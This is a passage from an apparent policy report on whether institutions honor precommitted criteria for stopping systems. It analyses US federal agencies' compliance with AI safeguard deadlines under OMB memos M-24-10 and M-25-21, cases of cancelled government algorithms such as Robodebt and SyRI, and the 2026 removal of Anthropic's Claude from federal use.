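GAO has recommended triggers other than capital, and regulators could use them to act earlier, but early signs of trouble are less reliable. If 20 of 1,000 banks will fail within two years, a warning sign that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 16 banks that will fail and 49 that won't. Regulators could not justify closing all 65, but it might be reasonable to require them all to stop growing and raise capital.

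The hospital's clause also has a lag. Suppose 100 patients a month trigger the sepsis alert, so a check on 400 patients takes four months. Two months after a check, the model's precision drops from 25% to 15%. The next check will include 200 patients from before the drop and 200 from after it, so measured precision will average about 20%, which is the withdrawal floor. The model will have a roughly even chance of passing. If it passes, nurses will use a failing model for another four months, until the problem shows up in a check that includes only patients from after the drop.

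The clause's warning threshold helps because the mixed sample has about an 84% chance of falling below 22%, which would start an investigation that could look at the most recent patients separately. The lag would be much longer for a model that predicts whether patients will survive the year, because the hospital would have to wait a year to learn whether the first prediction was right.

### What the decider stands to lose

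The three regimes differ in several ways at once:

| | Accelerated approval | Nunn-McCurdy | Prompt corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FDA, though companies usually withdraw first | The Pentagon | The bank's regulator, with the FDIC |
| What it measures | Results of a trial that the company runs | Unit cost against a baseline | Capital as a share of assets |
| How to get an exception | The FDA can simply not act | One certification by the Pentagon | Both agencies must agree, and renew every 90 days |
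| Main delay | Waiting for the trial, then for any appeal | Months of review, often after production has begun | Capital falls long after the bank is in trouble |
| What happened after the trigger | 12 of 18 failed indications withdrawn by 2021 | About 4 of 53 critical breaches led to cancellation | Banks generally closed promptly |

Precommitted criteria for stopping are honored more often when the agency that decides has less to gain from continuing. The Pentagon has the most to gain, because it wants the weapon. The FDA doesn't profit from a drug, but it did approve it, and patients may be pleading to keep it. The FDIC has the least to gain, because it loses money by waiting to close a failing bank.

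Who decides does not explain the whole difference among these cases. A closed bank is easier to replace than a canceled nuclear missile, because depositors can move to another bank over a weekend and the country has no other missile to buy. The bank record also leaves out some of the hardest cases, because in October 2008 the government put $125 billion into nine large banks before their capital could fall to the closure threshold. Finally, a missed trial goal, a 25% cost increase and a bank's near-insolvency are not equally good reasons to stop.

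Comparisons within a single regime avoid some of these problems and suggest that both explanations are partly right. Cancer drug withdrawals rose when the FDA became more insistent, before Congress gave it new powers. The Pentagon dropped OCX, which had a usable fallback, and kept Sentinel, whose fallback is a fifty-year-old missile.

The exception procedure is probably the easiest part of the banking rules for a hospital to copy. In the draft clause, the chief medical officer alone can keep a failing alert running for another 30 days, much as a federal agency's own AI officer can waive some requirements for the agency's AI. A rule modeled on banking would also require a signature from someone who pays if the extension goes badly, such as the hospital's malpractice insurer. An insurer might be too quick to refuse, since it gains little when an alert works. But the extension lasts only a month,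 and a chief medical officer with a strong case should be able to persuade a skeptical insurer.

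## What happened when US agencies had to fix or stop high-risk AI

US rules on federal AI use provide more direct evidence of how institutions treat AI systems than the cases of drugs, missiles and banks. From December 2024, federal agencies had to apply a list of safeguards to any AI system that could affect people's rights or safety, or stop using it. This is a non-compliance criterion, so an agency could keep a system by finishing the safeguards in time. The rule and its successor covered AI systems across most of the civilian government, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and others that help immigration officers identify people.

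### The first deadline

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, published a draft policy in November 2023 that gave agencies until August 1, 2024, to fix or stop using high-risk AI. Many commenters called that too soon, and OMB moved the deadline to December 1.

OMB replied to those comments in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It rejected a request to make agencies' budgets depend on compliance. Officials did not think it "necessary or appropriate to precommit" to such consequences. In the override model used earlier, this left the penalty S close to zero, apart from any embarrassment. Other commenters worried that agencies' chief AI officers could waive requirements too freely, and suggested time limits or a ban on waivers. OMB kept waivers but told the officers to recertify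 each one every year and publish their reasons.

The final rule, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (OMB memorandum M-24-10, 2024), required agencies to test each covered system in realistic conditions, assess its likely impact, get a review from someone who hadn't helped develop it, monitor it, and train its operators, among other things. Systems that affected people's rights also needed checks for discrimination, notice to people who received an unfavorable decision, and a way to opt out. If a system didn't meet every requirement by December 1, the agency had to stop using it until it did.

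M-24-10 also contained a risk-based criterion. An agency had to stop using a system as soon as practicable if the system's risks exceeded "an acceptable level" and the agency couldn't reduce them enough, but the agency itself decided what level was acceptable.

An agency that couldn't meet the deadline could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. It had to explain the delay, describe its interim protections and give a plan for finishing the work. This looks fairly strict on paper, since the decision was up to OMB rather than the agency, and OMB said it would not renew any extension.

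### 206 extensions

The CIO Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory*, a summary from a group of federal technology chiefs, counts 227 systems that affected rights or safety as of December 16, 2024. It also counts 206 extensions, which would be 91% of those systems. For extensions, OMB considered why an agency had missed the deadline, what it was doing to comply, and whether taking the system offline could interrupt critical government services.

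That last ground makes a system harder to stop the more an agency relies on it. It also favors agencies that have no fallback, like the hospital ward that stopped keeping manual charts. Under M-24-10, each agency had to work out how to decommission its existing systems without disrupting essential functions.

The 91% figure is less reliable than it looks. A Department of Homeland Security post (DHS, 2024) reported 39 covered systems and five extensions on the same date. If both government-wide totals include DHS, the other agencies had 201 extensions for only 188 covered systems, which is impossible. Either the 206 extensions include systems missing from the 227, or one of the totals leaves out DHS. Five weeks later, OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* listed 351 covered systems. If OMB granted no other extensions, the share of covered systems with extensions was 59%. The share among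 systems in use was probably higher, because some of the 351 were not yet in use and didn't need an extension.

DHS seems to have done much better than most agencies. It had 29 covered systems in use, and reported that 24 already complied and that it had issued no waivers. However, Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis* points out that DHS often certified its own compliance. Some of the extensions DHS requested were for surveillance tools, such as Babel, which monitors social media.

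Agencies can finish much of the required work and still need extensions for most systems, because a system must have every safeguard on a long list to comply. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* reports that by mid-December agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of covered systems and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Suppose a system must have nine safeguards, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready. The chance that all nine are ready is 0.8⁹, or about 13%, so about 87% of systems would miss the deadline even though agencies had finished four-fifths of the work. In practice, an office that has finished one safeguard has probably finished others too, which would lower the share of systems that miss the deadline.

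Such a rule has the same problem as a noisy trigger. OMB could hardly have switched off most of the government's important AI systems on one day just because many of them lacked one or two items. A rule that named the two or three safeguards whose absence justified a shutdown would have applied to fewer systems and might have been easier to enforce.

### A new rule before the extensions ran out

President Trump rescinded the executive order behind M-24-10 on his first day back in office, but the memo remained in force (Just Security, 2025). OMB replaced it on April 3, 2025, with M-25-21, the memo on "high-impact" AI. The longest extensions under M-24-10 would have run until December 2025, so we don't know whether OMB would have refused to renew them.

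The new memo still required agencies to stop using systems that lacked the safeguards. It set the deadline at April 3, 2026, 365 days after the memo's date. That was 20 months later than the date in the first draft. For a system that had received a full year's extension, the new memo added four months.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares the two memos and finds more continuity than the change of president would suggest. Sorelle Friedler contributed to the first memo while working in the Biden White House, so she has some stake in its survival. The main losses were the duty to notify people harmed by a decision and the right to opt out. Friedler and Selbst attribute the replacement partly to the new administration's opposition to the old memo's focus on equity. On that account, OMB wasn't trying to save particular systems, but the new deadline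 still let agencies keep using any that would have failed the old one.

The new memo also changed the ways in which an agency could keep using a system without the full set of safeguards:

| Route | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Up to a year, granted by OMB, with no renewal | None |
| Waiver | The agency's chief AI officer decides in writing and recertifies every year | The same |
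| Reclassification of a system presumed to be covered | The chief AI officer decides, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official" decides and notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Pilot | No general exemption for real-world use | Exempt if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it |

OMB stopped allowing extensions, which agencies had used more than any other way around the rule. It also made reclassification easier and created an exemption for pilots. If agencies take the easiest way around a rule, they should have switched from extensions to reclassification and pilots in 2026.

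The rules about who decides changed less. An agency still judged its own compliance, and the Executive Office of the President encouraged agencies to let the official responsible for a system's results accept its risks. This is nearly the opposite of the banking rule, which requires the deposit insurer's consent to a delay. By default, a system without safeguards still kept running until someone stopped it. The one real sunset clause in M-25-21 applies to the council of chief AI officers rather than to AI systems, and ends the council after five years unless OMB's director keeps it.

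### What agencies did by April 2026

In February, two months before the deadline, Weslan Hansen reported for the news site MeriTalk that the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact systems. Other parts of the Justice Department were in a similar position.

Just after the deadline, FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Their responses, described in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, ranged from reporting full compliance to not replying.

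The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most work to do. It filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact systems, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved another four systems from "deployed" to "pre-deployment" or "retired", so the requirements no longer applied to them. Whether the department honored the criterion depends on whether people actually stopped using all four.

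The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every system that fell short. This is the clearest claim by any agency that it followed the rule, but outsiders can't check it. Labor's earlier inventory didn't show which systems were high-impact, and its new inventory lists only one high-impact system, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact systems, two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The change may well have been correct, since an office assistant doesn't normally make decisions about people's rights or safety. But the department made the change in the inventory it posted around the deadline and did not answer FedScoop's questions about it.

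The Energy Department also had one of the few waivers in the government. It excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, even though the department didn't class the tool as high-impact and so didn't need a waiver. Waivers are probably rare because they take more work than reclassifying a system. A chief AI officer has to personally approve each waiver, report it to OMB and recertify it every year, whereas a reclassification needs only one written determination.

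The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified a records management system as not high-impact. Its one deployed high-impact system had not met all the requirements, and the agency said it was still checking the status of its systems. FedScoop's account gives no indication that EPA switched that system off in the meantime.

NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring plan as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, although its inventory showed that it had retired a high-impact pilot. The department's two remaining high-impact systems had no information about appeals.

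The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security (DHS) neither replied nor posted an update. A partial government shutdown had limited DHS's operations for more than 50 days, but the department had known about the deadline for a year. DHS's high-impact systems included Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph people and check their identity by biometric matching.

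### Homeland Security's late inventory

DHS posted its update in July, more than three months after the deadline. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had filled in most of the safeguard fields for its more than 50 high-impact systems and changed the status of several others.

Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information it had previously published. DHS also downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, but it publicly explained that the database works as an advanced search tool and that its results are not a principal basis for any decision.

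Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its license plate tracking tool back to "pilot", although DHS had reported it as operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress". The exemption in memo M-25-21 covers pilots of a "proposed" use, so a tool already in operation for months probably shouldn't qualify. Under the memo, agencies should still apply the safeguards to pilots where practicable.

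The Transportation Security Administration's entry for AskTSA, an assistant that sorted and summarized customers' questions, disappeared. The tool had been in use since December 2024, and DHS didn't say whether anyone had switched it off.

One system moved in the other direction when DHS raised a security screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact. The tool had gone live in June. DHS described the tool's safeguards but called an appeals process "not applicable".

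DHS also listed four retirements, three of which involved high-impact systems. The best known is ICE's Hurricane Score, in use since February 2019. It rated people living in the community during their immigration cases from one to five, with higher scores for those judged more likely to abscond. The agency also retired a résumé-screening tool only months after introducing it, and the Coast Guard retired a system for spotting people in distress in the water.

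These are real withdrawals, but it is unclear whether the rule caused them. DHS gave no reasons or exact dates. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, guessed that Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE in the way the agency hoped. Controversy may also have contributed, as it has to other cancellations of government algorithms. If ICE stopped using the score before April 3 because the score lacked safeguards, the agency honored the criterion on time. If it stopped in June for that reason, it was late. If the safeguards were complete, the criterion did not require ICE to stop.

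### Sorting the cases

The five outcomes defined at the start of the report fit the federal record only roughly:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Honored on time | Labor's unnamed systems, if its statement is accurate; some or all of the four at Veterans Affairs |
| Honored late | Possibly Hurricane Score and DHS's two other high-impact retirements |
| Extended or waived | The 206 extensions in 2024; every covered system when OMB reset the deadline in 2025 |
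| Defined away | The two Copilot tools, EPA's records system, the traveler identity tool, the visa database and the license plate tool |
| Dropped or ignored | Probably EPA's remaining high-impact system, and any DHS systems that ran without safeguards from April to July |

The table omits AskTSA because its entry was deleted, which could mean anything from a shutdown to a clerical change. It also omits the State Department's retired pilot because the rule exempted pilots.

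The two FedScoop articles from April and July name six systems that agencies relabeled so that the safeguards no longer applied. They also name three high-impact systems that DHS retired. Even if the four at Veterans Affairs count as withdrawals, the total is seven, about the same as the number relabeled. These counts don't measure how often agencies honored the rule, because reporters may notice odd relabeling more readily than quiet retirements, and some of the six relabeled systems may have complied anyway. The counts do fit the prediction that agencies would turn to reclassification and pilots once extensions were gone.

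The term "defined away" does not always imply wrongdoing. But under the earlier test, an honest change must be scheduled in advance and leave the old result on record. There is no sign that agencies had scheduled any of these six changes in advance, and DHS also removed the old information for the traveler identity tool. Even when the Pentagon re-baselined weapons programs, it left the original cost estimates on record.

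### Why the totals are hard to compare

The government-wide inventory for 2025 lists 445 high-impact systems, 27% more than the 351 rights- or safety-impacting systems listed in 2024. Their share of all reported systems fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. These figures are not reliable evidence that coverage expanded or that agencies tried to escape the rule, because the categories and the way agencies report have both changed.

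The 2025 category depends on whether an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. M-24-10 already used that phrase, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) explains that agencies in 2024 also had to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. A score that an officer reads alongside a case file might well influence the decision without being a principal basis for it. Friedler and Selbst note that the new memo also removed election systems and many education systems from the list of uses presumed to be covered.

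A change in NASA's reporting also accounts for more than a third of the apparent decline in the covered share. NASA went from 18 reported systems to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects, it told FedScoop. Almost none of these were high-impact. Without NASA, the covered share for 2025 would be about 14%.

Agencies put a further 110 systems in a new category for uses that are presumed high-impact but that the agency judged not to be. These are about a fifth of the 555 systems in the two groups combined. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Wirtschafter calls the "principal basis" test extremely narrow, and Friedler says it could serve as a loophole. Some of the 110 judgments must be right, because the presumption is meant to cover more systems than the final category, but nobody outside the agencies can tell how many.

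Brookings could match 207 of the systems covered in 2024 to entries from 2025 by agency and name. Of these, 175 kept the stricter label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement systems at the Justice Department. Eight other systems gained the label. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the system was not a principal basis for a decision.

A downgrade rate of 15% suggests that most agencies did not use the new definition to empty the category. But the true rate could be well above 15%, because the other 144 systems covered in 2024 had no match. Agencies may have renamed them, retired them or dropped them from the list, and any system reclassified under a new name would be among them.

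### Cheap overrides or real safeguards

The rule may have failed because it was easy to override. In 2024 an agency could get a year's delay by filling in a request, and OMB granted at least 206 of these requests. In 2026 an official could remove a system from the rule with a written determination. Neither memo set a penalty for missing the deadline, and DHS missed it by more than three months. In the override model, an agency with a useful system would have had little reason to switch it off.

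The other interpretation is that OMB wanted safeguards and got many of them. If every agency had complied in time, no systems would have been withdrawn, and people would have called the rule a success. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the deployed high-impact systems in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information. But by early April, Veterans Affairs, which has most of the government's high-impact systems, had completed the inventory fields for all 90 it was using. DHS had done most of this by July. The Texas sunset reviews likewise led to many reforms but few abolished agencies.

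The second reading depends on whether a completed field reflects a working safeguard. For one system, NASA's spokesperson gave a different answer from the one in the agency's inventory. Friedler also found that Veterans Affairs published less detail about its protections in 2025 than in 2024. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a digital rights group, reviewed the first year of M-25-21 and described it as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice".

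Some agencies may also have been unable to comply rather than unwilling. FedScoop (2025) reported that agencies cited much the same obstacles in their 2025 compliance plans as a year earlier, including poor data, old computer systems and a shortage of people with AI skills. Threatening to shut down a system doesn't give an agency skilled staff, but agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024. An agency that lacks the staff to check a system also has more reason to pause it than to keep running it unchecked.

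The two readings are partly compatible because they concern different systems. The deadline probably sped up work on systems whose safeguards an agency could finish. For the rest, the agency had to either stop using the system or find a way around the rule, and only these cases test whether a withdrawal criterion is honored. The evidence from them is limited, but it favors the first reading. Before the deadline, OMB excused nearly every agency that asked, as far as outsiders can tell, and afterwards agencies relabeled about as many systems as they withdrew.

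Agencies may still have finished their impact assessments only because they thought OMB could force them to stop using the AI. Testing this would require comparing these systems with similar ones that faced the same requirements without the threat of shutdown, but OMB applied the threat to all covered systems at once.

### What the public record leaves out

The most useful figures would be how many systems lacked required safeguards on April 3, 2026, and how many of those were still running a week later, but no public source gives them. Veterans Affairs, for example, removed four systems from use. If those were the only ones that failed, it honored every trigger. But its inventory would look the same if 40 had failed and officials had completed the paperwork for the other 36 after the deadline, in which case it would have honored 10%.

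OMB has published the number of extensions it granted, but not the number it refused. If it refused even 20% of requests, its decisions would look much less like a formality. More than 300 entries in the 2025 inventory, around 9%, are retired systems, but the total doesn't separate systems that failed a requirement from those that agencies replaced or no longer needed.

The inventories also depend on what agencies choose to report. ICE had used a high-impact translation tool for about a year before the DHS inventory listed it as deployed. The Justice Department withheld some information from its inventory. The FBI listed its use of Amazon's Rekognition, an image recognition service, in 2023, but FedScoop found no entry for it in the department's 2024 inventory. GAO had found some earlier inventories incomplete and inaccurate, and the Center for Democracy & Technology still complained in April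 2026 of missing details and unclear risk classifications. The inventories don't cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so they leave out some of the systems that would probably be hardest to switch off.

OMB could fix much of this by requiring agencies to give every system a permanent identification number and to record the date and reason for every status change. The next DHS inventory will be a small test even without those requirements. Pilots are supposed to be limited in duration, so if ICE's license plate tool is still labeled a pilot in 2027, that label will be hard to defend.

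## Why government algorithms have been cancelled

DHS gave no reason for retiring Hurricane Score, so outsiders can't tell whether the April deadline had anything to do with it. Other governments have also dropped algorithms, and some of those decisions are documented in court rulings, news reports and official reviews. These records suggest that governments usually drop them because outsiders object or the results disappoint, and rarely because a system has met a condition written down beforehand.

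### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 cases in which an automated decision system was paused, cancelled or ruled out in advance. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, found them by asking experts in several countries for examples during 2020 and by searching news reports, government documents and organizations' websites. Thirty-three cases were in North America, 21 in Europe (ten of them in the UK) and seven in Australia and New Zealand. More than half (32) involved policing or the courts. Twelve involved welfare and the detection of benefit fraud, five involved child protection, and only one was in health.

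The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to influence each decision, about 2.4 per case on average, so the shares add up to far more than 100%:

| Factor | Cases | Share of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 | 43% |
| Critical press investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
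| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Company stopped offering the system | 3 | 5% |

Doubts about effectiveness top the list, which suggests that performance matters more for algorithms than it did for the British agencies that missed their targets. But an agency under attack may prefer blaming a weak tool or a tight budget to admitting that its critics were right. When the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a system that predicted where crimes would happen, their chief cited the pandemic's effect on the budget. A campaigner who had opposed the system for years credited his group's organizing. Redden and colleagues concede that they often couldn't tell how much press coverage had influenced a decision.

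Only ten of the 19 cases counted as legal action were legal challenges, eight of which had succeeded. In the other nine, city councils banned facial recognition or predictive policing.

Many of the 61 cases were also not withdrawals in this report's sense. In 18 of them, authorities banned or suspended a technology that, as far as the researchers could tell, they had not yet adopted. Three more systems were cancelled during development and nine after a pilot. The other 31 were already in use, like the hospital's alert model. A legal challenge or government review led to cancellation in 18 of these 31 cases, and 17 involved critical press coverage.

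None of the ten categories is a criterion set beforehand, and the study's accounts of the US and Canadian cases, more than half of all cases, don't mention one. The nearest equivalents are pilots. Los Angeles County tested a risk score on past reports of child abuse and dropped it after finding a false positive rate of 95%. Police in Ottawa tried facial recognition for three months and did not continue. The German state of Baden-Württemberg stopped using PRECOBS, which predicted burglaries, after a four-year trial and a disappointing independent evaluation.

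A pilot works a little like a sunset clause, because someone has to decide to continue it. But the study's summaries of these three pilots include no pass mark, so officials apparently decided what was good enough after seeing the results.

### From first complaint to shutdown

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against, including some run by companies. By the time they wrote, their owners had abandoned 24 and were still using the other 16.

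They divide a campaign into six phases, which can overlap or repeat. People discover that an algorithm exists or causes harm, then gather evidence about it. In Missouri, for example, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed formula would affect 1,200 patients. Critics publicize their findings and argue with the algorithm's owner, who decides whether to repair it, keep it or drop it. In the last phase, the wind-down, the owner may revisit decisions the algorithm influenced.

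A written withdrawal criterion could replace most of this process, because critics would not have to find the problem and then persuade others that it matters.

In most of the 24 abandonments, the owner chose to cancel the system. Cancellations that courts or regulators forced under existing law took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers spent about 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to get a settlement over a formula that had cut home care budgets.

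An owner's decision to cancel a tool can still be a response to outside pressure. Oregon's human services department decided to stop using a tool for screening child welfare calls two weeks after an Associated Press story about it, and after a US senator had asked about racial bias. The pilot had already run for four years, so the timing suggests that officials would not have made the decision that month without the story.

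Pressure can also lead a company to fix its system. After independent researchers found flaws in Epic's sepsis model, the company overhauled it and recommended training it on each hospital's own data.

The 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns, because Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented cases and counted a product as abandoned if even one user dropped it. For example, they counted PredPol as abandoned, although dozens of US cities had contracts for it and some kept theirs after others cancelled.

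### Robodebt and the advice that didn't stop it

Australia's Robodebt scheme, launched in 2016, looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain the gap, the system could spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The yearly total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$13,000 as unreported income for the half-year on benefits.

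In late 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging income this way was inconsistent with the law. The scheme went ahead anyway, and a royal commission traced how in its 2023 report. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The government didn't appeal, so the ruling helped only the people in those cases and the scheme kept running. A law firm reached a similar conclusion in 2018, but the department that had asked for the advice left it in draft.

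The Solicitor-General advised the government in September 2019 that the method was unlawful. That November, officials stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. A later settlement, worth about A$1.8 billion, combined refunds, cancelled debts and compensation.

Averaging ended nearly five years after the first legal warning. Redden and colleagues point out that the scheme continued through government reviews, press coverage and a public campaign, while people who owed nothing lost housing or fell ill. Michigan's MiDAS system for detecting unemployment fraud followed a similar course. It reportedly produced 40,000 false accusations within two years, and the state stopped its automated fraud assessments after federal pressure and a lawsuit.

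Robodebt supports the inertia view, but it also shows a design failure. Australia already had a criterion for withdrawing the scheme, because government programs have to be lawful. It needed someone other than the departments running the scheme to declare it unlawful. Those departments could disregard advice, leave it in draft and accept tribunal losses one case at a time. In the override model used earlier, each of these steps was a small burden compared with giving up the savings they expected.

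A better rule might have suspended new debts within 14 days of any written advice that the method was unlawful, unless the Solicitor-General disagreed. Officials might then have avoided asking for written advice, so the rule would also have needed a scheduled legal review.

### SyRI and a ruling on the whole system

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records from different agencies to identify people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The government had used it in some form since 2008, and a 2014 law set out its powers. A coalition of privacy and civil rights groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended.

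The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law behind SyRI didn't strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy, partly because outsiders had no way to check how the system worked. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that SyRI's investigations had not found any new fraud, but poor results weren't the legal ground. A system can therefore perform badly and still be cancelled for an unrelated reason, so it is hard to tell from cancellations alone what institutions respond to. Johnson and colleagues say SyRI wrongly flagged thousands of people, but they seem to have confused it with a separate Dutch scandal over childcare benefits.

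SyRI also shows that the form of a legal challenge can matter. Australians who went to the tribunal were contesting their own debts, so the government could lose a case without changing anything for everyone else. The Dutch groups challenged the law behind SyRI, so a single ruling ended the whole system. Like the deciders that worked well in other fields, the court had the power to end the system and nothing to gain from keeping it, but getting a ruling took years and a coalition with lawyers.

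The Dutch parliament later passed a broader data-sharing law that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". Whether the government honored the ruling depends partly on whether the new powers repeat what the court objected to.

### A tool that added too little

The US Department of Veterans Affairs had much less trouble ending SoKAT, a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the department retired it in January 2023 because it added too little. That was more than a year before M-24-10 set federal deadlines, so those deadlines can't have been the reason.

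SoKAT shows that agencies sometimes stop using an algorithm without outsiders forcing them to. But it was an easy case, because ending a tool that contributes little causes little disruption. The department also doesn't appear to have committed in advance to how much SoKAT had to contribute.

The reason for its retirement suggests a gap in the draft hospital clause, which tests only whether alerts are correct. Suppose 25 of every 100 sepsis alerts are correct, but nurses have already started treatment in 24 of those 25 cases. The model passes its 20% floor while giving one useful warning per 100 alerts. The hospital could catch this by recording whether treatment had begun before each alert and setting a second floor for the share of alerts that are correct and arrive before treatment.

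Other offices may not learn from SoKAT. GAO found that Veterans Affairs and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from the AI they bought. Officials said their policies didn't require it.

### Removing Claude by order

The largest recent withdrawal of AI from the US government began on February 27, 2026, when President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use" of Anthropic's technology, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When agencies adopted Claude, no one had made such a disagreement a criterion for withdrawing it.

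The order was ambiguous about how soon agencies had to stop using the technology. It allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War". PBS took this to mean that the Pentagon had six months and most other agencies had to stop at once, while FedScoop reported that agencies already using the technology had six months.

The affected civilian uses included report writing at the Commerce Department, a coding pilot at Idaho National Laboratory and document summarization for Customs and Border Protection. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, announced it was removing Anthropic from its AI platform and its main purchasing schedule (GSA). Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026) described a similar pledge from the Treasury.

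The civilian ban doesn't seem to have lasted. Popular AI (2026) explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that on August 27 a federal judge in California permanently blocked the wider measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. By September civilian buyers could get Claude through a government-wide deal at $1 per user, and Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that the offer would run until October 31.

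The Pentagon did carry out its removal, though its deadline moved twice:

| Basis for the deadline | Date |
|---|---|
| Six months from the February 27 announcement | August 27 |
| 180 days from a March 6 memo | September 2 |
| 180 days from an almost identical April 2 memo | September 29 |

These dates come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Part of the delay was administrative. The Air Force took until May 21 to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Contractors also had to find out which of their suppliers' products relied on Claude.

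The March memo allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" for critical national security work with no workable alternative, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Units seeking one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. CBS News reported that only the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could approve it. In June a presidential memorandum also allowed a waiver for Claude Mythos, a more capable model that the National Security Agency was using (Breaking Defense, 2026).

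In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven, a platform for analyzing intelligence, had switched "months ago". An appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), when the switch was nearly finished. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026). It is unclear how many exemptions Davies granted, so some uses may have continued.

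The removal took about seven months, several weeks longer than first announced. That is fast for a department that took almost ten years to give up on OCX after its cost breach. The removal weakens the argument that an institution can't remove an AI system once many other systems depend on it.

But the Pentagon replaced one company's models with others and kept Maven running. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir supplies Maven, so it had an interest in saying this. Still, the work clearly continued, so the case is closer to a hospital changing vendors than to a hospital giving up its sepsis alert.

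Claude's removal had little to do with how well it performed, much as changes of political control have ended agencies regardless of their results. The episode is good evidence that a determined leader can get a model removed, but it doesn't show that the same leader would act on a bad performance figure.

### The cancellations that nobody sees

Researchers find cancelled systems mainly through news stories, court records and campaigners. A system that an agency retires quietly is much harder to find, and one that should have been cancelled but wasn't may never attract attention. This makes outside pressure look more important than it is, because the publicity that pushes an agency to cancel a system also alerts researchers to it.

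An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose governments run 1,000 algorithms, and 200 of them are bad enough to cancel. Critics expose 40 of the 200, and governments cancel 30 of those. Agencies quietly retire another 20 of the 200 for meeting a written criterion, and researchers hear about two of them. The researchers would find 32 cancellations and attribute 94% of them to outside pressure. The true share would be 30 of 50, or 60%, and 150 bad algorithms would still be running.

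Many systems have probably been retired quietly. The retired systems in the 2025 federal inventory outnumber the cases Redden and colleagues found by about five to one, although many were probably routine replacements.

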